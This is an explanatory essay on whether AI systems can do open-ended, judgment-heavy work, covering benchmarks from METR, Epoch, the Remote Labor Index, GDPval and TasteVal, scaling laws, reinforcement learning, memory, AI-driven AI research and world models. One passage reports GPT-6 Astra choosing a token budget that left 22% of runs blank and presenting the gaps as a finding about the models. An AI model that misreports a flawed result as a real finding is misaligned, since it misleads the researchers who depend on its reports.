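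People can read and grade the work instead, but their standards shift. Tim Schipper judged eight of the 234 entries at an AI safety competition in September 2026 and read seven of them in one long evening. A script he had set up showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level (Schipper, 2026, *Eight reports, one bar*). One judge's grading of eight reports is little evidence of how large such shifts usually are. But a shift of that size could decide a comparison between a model and a person if the grader read all of one's work before the other's.

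Most benchmarks leave out open-ended work that needs judgment. The newsletter Understanding AI describes typical benchmark tasks as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". The writer Ramez Naam sees this as selection bias, because researchers who need to grade results mechanically as pass or fail end up choosing clear-cut tasks (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

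### METR's two judgment tasks

METR added two open-ended tasks to its November 2026 update, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful.

Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since a design above it did not count as useful. METR's staff are good judges of this work because they design evaluations for a living, but they are a small group with shared tastes.

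In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters beyond philosophy because developers could train models on open-ended work much more cheaply if other models could grade it. But a grader that can't tell a good argument from a bad one would reward the wrong answers.

Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be used to calculate a doubling time, so these results do not yield a trend like the one for time horizons. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

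Epoch has its own test, InnovationEval, of whether AI can automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) sums up the early evidence as "No". AI can still speed up research without taking it over, for example when researchers hand it the coding but still decide what to try. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two.

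### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch tests models on work its staff do regularly. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the output against the same list of requirements it would use for a person.

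Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if a person had submitted it. The next round included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two lead Epoch's index of general AI capability, which combines many benchmarks, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that they too fell short of the employee standard.

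In October, GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgment when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its code ran, and no error message would have revealed the problem, but a careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank.

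Fable 5.1 had trouble with taste. Epoch gave it many examples of the organization's style and asked for a graphic, and it made a chart with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple one.

Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. This comparison is more informative than one between two benchmarks, because the same organization set both kinds of task and judged them by its own standards.

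A score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and usable work has to meet all of them. Suppose that a piece of work has ten requirements and that a model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
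| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern would be similar. Scores can rise for a long time with little effect on how much work a company can hand over to AI, before a small further rise has a large effect.

Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch partly automated that step and dropped it from the test, which made the test harder. If Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, models will keep failing the test no matter how much of Epoch's work they take over.

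### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, 3D modeling, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the standard is quality that a paying client would accept.

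The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out, which is six projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the results of July 2026, eight months later:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous leader) | 4.2% |

The best rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, doubling about every three months. Some of the increase came from better harnesses, which the Center for AI Safety introduced along with the new models. Several stronger models have come out since July, so the best rate is probably higher now.

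### Office work against an expert

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, makes AI look far more capable. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose members together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks, according to *GDPval* (2025). An expert in the field sees the assignment and ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional, according to Epoch AI.

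GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, calls this a win rate, but OpenAI's figure counts ties as well as wins, so two equally good professionals would each score above 50% if graders called any ties. If 20% of their comparisons were ties, for example, each would win 40% of the time and score 60%, which is still below GPT-5.2's score.

The scores depended heavily on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that, in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons on PDFs, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides, but only 14% on plain text. Graders may have been impressed by attractive layout, which plain text doesn't have, or the plain-text assignments may have depended more on deciding what to say.

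### Why the results are so far apart

The tests differ in their tasks, their graders and what they count as success:

| Test | Who grades | What counts as success | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation design | METR's researchers | A design they find useful | No successes (November 2026) |
| Epoch's work tasks | Epoch, with its rubric for employees | Meeting every requirement | No model met the standard (November 2026) |
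| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety | Work at least as good as the professional's, which a client would accept | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation, who don't know which version is the AI's | A win or tie against a professional | 70.9% (December 2025) |

The highest score in the table is also the oldest, so newer models can't explain the gap. GPT-5 has results on both of the broader tests. Its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 1.7%, according to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues. On GDPval, it won 22% of comparisons on plain text, the format in which models did worst.

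The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the difference. GDPval's tasks have clear instructions and involve documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files. Many of the freelance projects are visual, and models are still worse at interpreting images than text. An agent that can't tell whether its animation looks right will fail even if its judgment is otherwise good, so the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure judgment alone.

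Whether somebody has to use the result also matters. A GDPval grader only picks the better of two pieces of work. The grader never has to decide how good is good enough, which avoids the problem of a shifting standard but also means that a win doesn't show the work was ready to send. A freelance client needs every file to be there and to open. The same reader reports that 45.6% of the failed freelance projects were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, so many of the failures were not a matter of taste.

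GDPval is the better guide for a manager who reads every draft before it goes out. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test are more useful for judging whether the manager could skip that review.

### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how their models do on tasks from their own employees. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on these tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

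Naam estimated time horizons from general benchmark scores and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google about real use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which would make those horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

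Those ratios are uncertain. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from an index, and nobody measured it on METR's tasks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam addresses this objection in a reply to critics. Even if the true ratios were a tenth as large, a horizon measured on tidy tasks would be a poor guide to what an employee can delegate to a model.

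### Ng's test of several days

Andrew Ng has proposed a test that would include the messy parts of a job. He published it on January 2, 2026, in his newsletter, The Batch, and called it the "Turing-AGI Test". Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the setup:

- The test subject is either a computer or a skilled professional, working through a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom.
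- A judge designs a "multi-day experience" of work and does not reveal it in advance. The subject might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout.
- The computer passes if it can do the work "as well as a skilled human".

Ng complained that when researchers fix a test's questions in advance, developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. The original Turing test lets the judge ask anything, but he objected that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on it, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

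Ng's one-second rule covered mental tasks that take a "typical person" less than a second, while the new test covers work that takes a skilled professional three eight-hour days, or 86,400 seconds. The two also have different purposes. The rule was for picking tasks to automate, while the new test is meant to show when AI can do whatever a remote worker can.

The training period is the best part of the proposal because none of the other tests in the table measures whether a system gets better at a job over several days of feedback, which is much of what an employer wants from a new employee. But Ng did not specify how many judges or jobs a system would have to face. Passing as a call center operator would fall far short of his definition of general intelligence, so judges would have to test the system on many different jobs. They would also have to decide whether it did as well as the professional,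 which brings back the problem of inconsistent graders.

Ng wrote that it would be good if every system failed, because this would dampen hype and make a collapse in investment less likely.

### A separate ability, or too little training?

There are two main explanations for why AI lags at open-ended work. Judgment may be a separate ability that models don't acquire by getting better at code and mathematics. Or models may be weak at it because developers have trained them mostly on tasks whose results can be checked.

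Recent progress favors the training explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models work on without external tools. A program can score those problems too, so a lack of judgment does not obviously explain the slower progress. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on this setup. It also warns that it had only about a year of data from before models that think arrived, which is too little to detect a speed-up reliably.

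GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget fits the other explanation better. The model had enough skill to run the experiment, but it did not treat the result as suspect. Still, models have moved from clearly below METR's bar for evaluation design to just above it in a year. Either progress on checkable tasks carries over to some extent, or developers have found ways to train on work that people have to grade. Either way, today's methods can improve judgment somewhat.

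The two explanations are hard to separate because the tasks that need the most judgment are usually also the ones models have been trained on least. Researchers could get around this by collecting pairs of old project proposals where both projects went ahead and one clearly worked out better. Choosing the better project from the proposals takes judgment, but the right answer is already known. A developer could train a model on many such pairs and then compare it with experts on projects from other fields that finished after the training data ended.

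If the problem is a shortage of training, the model should catch up with the experts, and independent graders should also find that its own project plans have improved. If judgment is a separate ability, the model should improve in the fields it trained on but stay behind the experts in new ones, however many pairs it trains on. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a model that fell short might only have needed more pairs, and even 10,000 pairs require 20,000 finished projects.

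## Could today's methods be extended to general intelligence?

The companies that build language models hope to reach general intelligence by extending methods they already use. They train larger models, reward them for solving problems, give them memory, and increasingly have them do AI research. The leading companies do all of this at once, so it is often hard to tell which method produced an improvement.

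### Making models larger

Some people think today's models could reach general intelligence through scaling alone, which means training a bigger network on more data with more computing power. *Position* (2026), which disagrees, quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2022 that "scaling data, compute and parameters" could produce an agent that does many tasks and needs little extra data to learn others.

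The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the historical case for scaling in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, researchers had tried to program in what masters understand, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and vision. His lesson favors methods that keep improving with more computing power, but it does not show that language models are the best of them.

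Researchers can predict what scaling will do to a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, known as a scaling law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. The formula gives these results, starting with a model the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla:

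| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1 in 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1 in 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1 in 5.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1 in 5.4 |

Each 100-fold increase in computing power halves the part of the loss that training can still remove. These shrinking gains are *Position*'s main objection to relying on scaling alone. The last rows also require enormous amounts of text, and people write new text much more slowly than companies buy chips.

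Supporters can answer that loss is a poor measure of usefulness. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a small drop in average loss may come from the few on which a proof or a program depends. When work has to meet many requirements, a small gain in reliability can also suddenly make it usable. But for the same reason, supporters can't use a formula for loss to predict at what size a model would start to judge research plans well, or whether it ever would.

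*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied why Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Growing compute may still account for much of the steady progress underlying this latest speed-up.

### Rewarding success on checkable tasks

Training on text teaches a model to write what people would write, whether or not it is right. Published text also contains many finished solutions but few of the false starts that led to them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is meant to supply this missing practice:

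1. A developer gives the model a task with a result that a program can score, such as a math problem with a known answer.
2. The model makes several rollouts, each with its own thinking.
3. The program scores every rollout.
4. Training makes the tokens in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.
5. The developer repeats this with a great many tasks.

In a simple version, each rollout gets a weight equal to its score minus the group's average. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight rollouts (1 − 0.99⁸). Developers therefore need tasks that the model already solves occasionally, and harder ones become useful as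 it improves.

If rollouts with longer thinking succeed more often, training makes longer thinking more common, without anyone having to specify how long the model should think. Longer thinking also gives the model more computing steps per answer.

The best evidence for this method comes from mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Around October 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, in 88 hours. Larger models contributed to this progress along with reinforcement learning, but progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer.

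It is much less clear whether these gains carry over to work that no program can check. Even within mathematics, Toby Ord sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields to study.

Research proposals are a harder case, because nobody can score them automatically. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that people agree on 77% of such pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

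With so few pairs, luck could move the model's score by about ten points in either direction, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who could all prefer a project that later fails. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers could train directly on benchmarks like this one. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that this would help much with other hard-to-check work, because models would probably already be much stronger in general if practice on one such benchmark carried over very well. The same person thought that many such benchmarks could help developers find training methods that do carry over.

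Patel replies to doubters that AI may not need this kind of judgment to change the world. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to invent new fields of mathematics. He thinks well-defined problems matter even more in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model.

### Letting models keep what they learn

A trained model does not learn from its work unless someone adds a way for it to do so, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack learning abilities. He thinks people are wrong to assume that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work.

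The simplest remedy is for the agent to write down what it has learned in a file. At the start of the next task, its harness finds the relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. People can read and correct the notes. But the agent has to recognize what will matter later, and some skills are hard to put into words. An experienced engineer may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound.

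An agent's notes also accumulate. At 10,000 tokens a day, they would reach 2.5 million tokens after 250 working days, so a harness may have the model summarize older text and continue from the summary. Compressing the year's notes a hundredfold would reduce them to 25,000 tokens but lose details, and an odd reading that seemed unimportant in March may explain a fault in October.

A more ambitious method is to keep training the model, so that experience changes its weights. This could preserve skills that notes can't describe. But each weight contributes to many abilities, so training on a new task can damage old ones, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

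One partial solution, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. The addition is the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which have 131,072 numbers in total. A company can remove the addition if it does harm, but the company still has to decide which parts of a working day are worth learning from and test every customized copy.

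Memory has already produced large gains over short periods. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when the harness kept its earlier thinking. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models learn from a series of experiments. Each run could last up to 120 hours and had 40 hours of GPU time. After the first 30 GPU hours, GPT-5 further improved its chosen solution in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

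A game or a five-day project is still very short compared with a career. In March 2025, a panel of 24 AI researchers listed fundamental shortcomings of current AI designs, including the inability to learn continuously, poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Planning has improved a great deal since then. Daniel Kokotajlo expects slow learning to disappear too, once AI automates AI research and progress speeds up.

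### Having AI do AI research

AI research could become a feedback loop. An AI would propose a change to how companies train or run models, write the code, run an experiment and interpret the result. Successful changes would go into a better model, which would do the next round of research. If the loop works, nobody needs to know in advance what today's models lack, because the loop would find it, including a way to learn continuously.

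Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose that AI's efficiency doubles in the first 12 months, and that every doubling also doubles the research AI gets done in a month:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
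| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is impossible, so something would have to stop the process. The disagreement is about how many doublings would happen first. The calculation also assumes that better software alone can double the amount of research, even though experiments need chips and time.

According to METR, AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The company invited METR to examine its internal data, and a small team spent 11 weeks doing so and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

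The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

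Other figures from inside the companies measure how much work researchers now give to AI, but not how much it helps. Anthropic says Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer. Patel cites both figures as evidence that the loop has begun.

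### What could slow the loop down

Faster coding speeds up research only until other work becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a research result takes five hours of coding and five hours of other work, and neither can replace the other. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the result takes 5.5 hours instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up could not exceed two. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon study, used a model of this kind to analyze Anthropic's claims, though some of his colleagues disagree with its assumptions.

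METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Outsiders therefore have little evidence on whether such a bottleneck exists, which is the most important question for recursive self-improvement.

Computing power is the most obvious possible bottleneck. A thousand AI researchers can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon but may have to wait weeks for the chips to run them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* points out that a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. Choosing experiments well can therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips.

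### How efficiently do models choose experiments?

TasteVal measures this skill separately from coding. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiment to run and what to conclude from the results. Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code, for every model and every human expert, and is not told whose experiments it is coding.

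Whoever designs the experiments sees a score on practice data after each one, but the final score comes from hidden data. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard.

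A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Jaffe and Sherburn compare these times at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model took 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert had reached that score after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

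| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | Not given |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 beat the best experts at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a person. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, down from every 14 months before that.

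The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's final score, shows no such acceleration. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can be right because the multiplier can double when the research results improve only slightly. For example, if an expert's score climbs for 20 hours and then hardly moves, a model that ends up only slightly better may pass the expert's final score after 20 hours and get a multiplier of 2.

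The models also had a weakness they could not detect from their scores. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, contained an invented component, meaning one absent from the published literature. The human experts invented no components either, so this result does not by itself show a serious limit. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known method. Combining known ideas may be the best strategy when working for 40 hours on one chip.

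It's debatable how much AI progress requires more than combining known ideas. Patel cites a researcher, Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Attention, its central mechanism, was known before the 2017 transformer paper. If many advances are like this, an AI that tirelessly tries such combinations could make substantial progress. But the right combination is easier to see in hindsight, when we know which of the many possible ones worked.

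TasteVal's tasks are easier to check than most research at AI companies, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. The model also never has to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and practice data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to be sure of either drop, and the experts never worked under these conditions.

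Opus 5.0 was still more than nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on the harder version. On these tasks at least, most of the improvement between the two models remained when they had to work out for themselves what counted as success. This is better evidence of transfer than any test in which a model can see its score, although these tasks were still scored.

### How experts divide

In early 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents to a survey of AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. AAAI (2025), a large scientific association for AI, published the survey with its panel's report. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the survey result as a judgment on language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general.

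*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about 67% of the respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies. Academics may be less invested in scaling, but they also see less of companies' unreleased work. The survey came out before nearly all the results described here. It also asked only about scaling, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AI research agents to find whatever is missing.

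Surveys about timing are older still. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the latest large survey, which researchers answered in 2023, gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. They add that people with similar training, at the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

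Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil mainly doubts the feedback loop. For it to continue with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, better AI researchers would have to keep finding large efficiency gains. He thinks the evidence that they would is too weak to justify much confidence.

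| Person | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 1-in-3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance before 2029 of AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of the outcome Kokotajlo expects before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation |

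The forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table's four forecasts describe different events, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. Full automation, for instance, could come years after an AI that outperforms every expert, because companies would still have to put that AI to use.

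Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

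## Would general intelligence need a different design?

Some researchers think language models lack something that neither larger networks nor more practice on checkable tasks will supply, but they disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun wants machines that can predict what will happen in the physical world. François Chollet and Gary Marcus want to combine learned guesses with explicit programs or rules. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions. Others think a machine needs a body for general intelligence.

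### Predicting what matters instead of every pixel

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His startup, AMI, builds world models, which predict how a situation will change, especially after an action. A toddler makes similar predictions, such as that a cup will fall off the edge of a table, long before reading about gravity. AMI has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

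One way to build a world model is to train a network to generate the next frame of a video. But much of a frame is unpredictable and doesn't matter. If a car drives past a tree, the network has to predict how every leaf will move. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts only an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the next frame.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe a simple version with two networks. The encoder turns the picture at time t, oₜ, into an embedding zₜ. The predictor takes zₜ and an action aₜ and guesses the next embedding, ẑₜ₊₁. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

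loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × R(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. If the predictor predicts (1.4, 2.0) and the encoder turns the real next frame into (1.5, 1.8), the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

If this were the only term, the encoder could minimize it by giving every picture the same embedding. The predictor would then always be right, but the embeddings would contain no information about the pictures. Researchers call this collapse, and R(Z) prevents it by penalizing a batch of embeddings, Z, if its distribution isn't a bell curve in every direction. Maes and colleagues check 1,024 random directions and set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.1. The training data are recordings of pictures and actions, and nobody has to label them or say which actions were good.

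A robot can use the trained model to plan:

1. The encoder converts the current camera picture and a picture of the goal into embeddings.
2. A computer generates many random sequences of actions, and the predictor works out the embedding to which each would lead.
3. The computer keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's embedding, generates new ones like them, and repeats the process.
4. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes another picture and plans again.

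The robot replans often because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate.

The model has only 15 million parameters and can train on one graphics chip in a few hours. In simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, it planned up to 48 times as fast as a rival based on a large pretrained vision network and did about as well. V-JEPA 2, a much larger model, learned from internet video and then from a modest amount of robot data. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 can guide a robot arm through tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do.

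*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan one action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels. But someone reaching for a cup makes such decisions in a fraction of a second. These are one-second tasks by Ng's standard, and a machine that takes 16 seconds to plan each one could not do many of the jobs that include them.

The planning method also needs a picture of the goal. This works for a block but not for a good research plan, which has no particular appearance. *VJEPA* (2026) summarizes LeCun's more ambitious full proposal, in which the machine would make predictions at several levels and over several timescales. To get to an airport, for instance, it might first predict that a taxi would take it there and then work out how to reach the street. The tests on blocks and cubes do not show that a machine can learn such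 a hierarchy. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the approach but found current models brittle.

If models that generate pixels succeeded, that would count against LeCun's view. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The company says the model keeps improving with more training compute. If robots could plan as well with such a model as with one that predicts embeddings, predicting embeddings would save computing power but would not be necessary for intelligence.

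### Proposing a program and testing it

Marcus thinks neural networks are bad at learning rules that hold for every case. One of his examples, from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the network never has to produce a 1 in the last place during training, and it gets odd numbers wrong. A program with the rule "return the input" works for all numbers. Marcus therefore wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and variables.

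Chollet's case starts from learning efficiency. A short program can state a rule exactly after two or three examples, but the number of possible programs is enormous. If each line could be any of 100 instructions, there would be 10 billion five-line programs. Chollet wants a neural network to guess which programs are worth trying. *ARC Prize 2025*, which he co-wrote, describes the main development of that year's contest as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one task, using feedback on each attempt.

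Frieder's system for the 2026 contest works this way on the grid puzzles. Take the puzzle in which black cells turn yellow if a green wall encloses them. In the example shown earlier, every enclosed space was a single cell. Suppose that a second example has a space of two cells:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| · G G · | · G G · |
| G · · G | G Y Y G |
| · G G · | · G G · |

The loop could then go as follows:

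1. An agent notices that each yellow cell in the earlier example has green on all four sides. It writes a program that colors such cells, and the program passes.
2. The program fails the second example, where each enclosed cell has another black cell next to it. The agent can see exactly which two cells are wrong.
3. The agent revises the rule to color any black cell that has green somewhere to its left and somewhere to its right in the same row. The new program passes both examples.
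4. Another agent, working separately, has written a program that starts at the edge of the grid, moves through connected black cells, and colors every black cell it cannot reach. This program also passes both.
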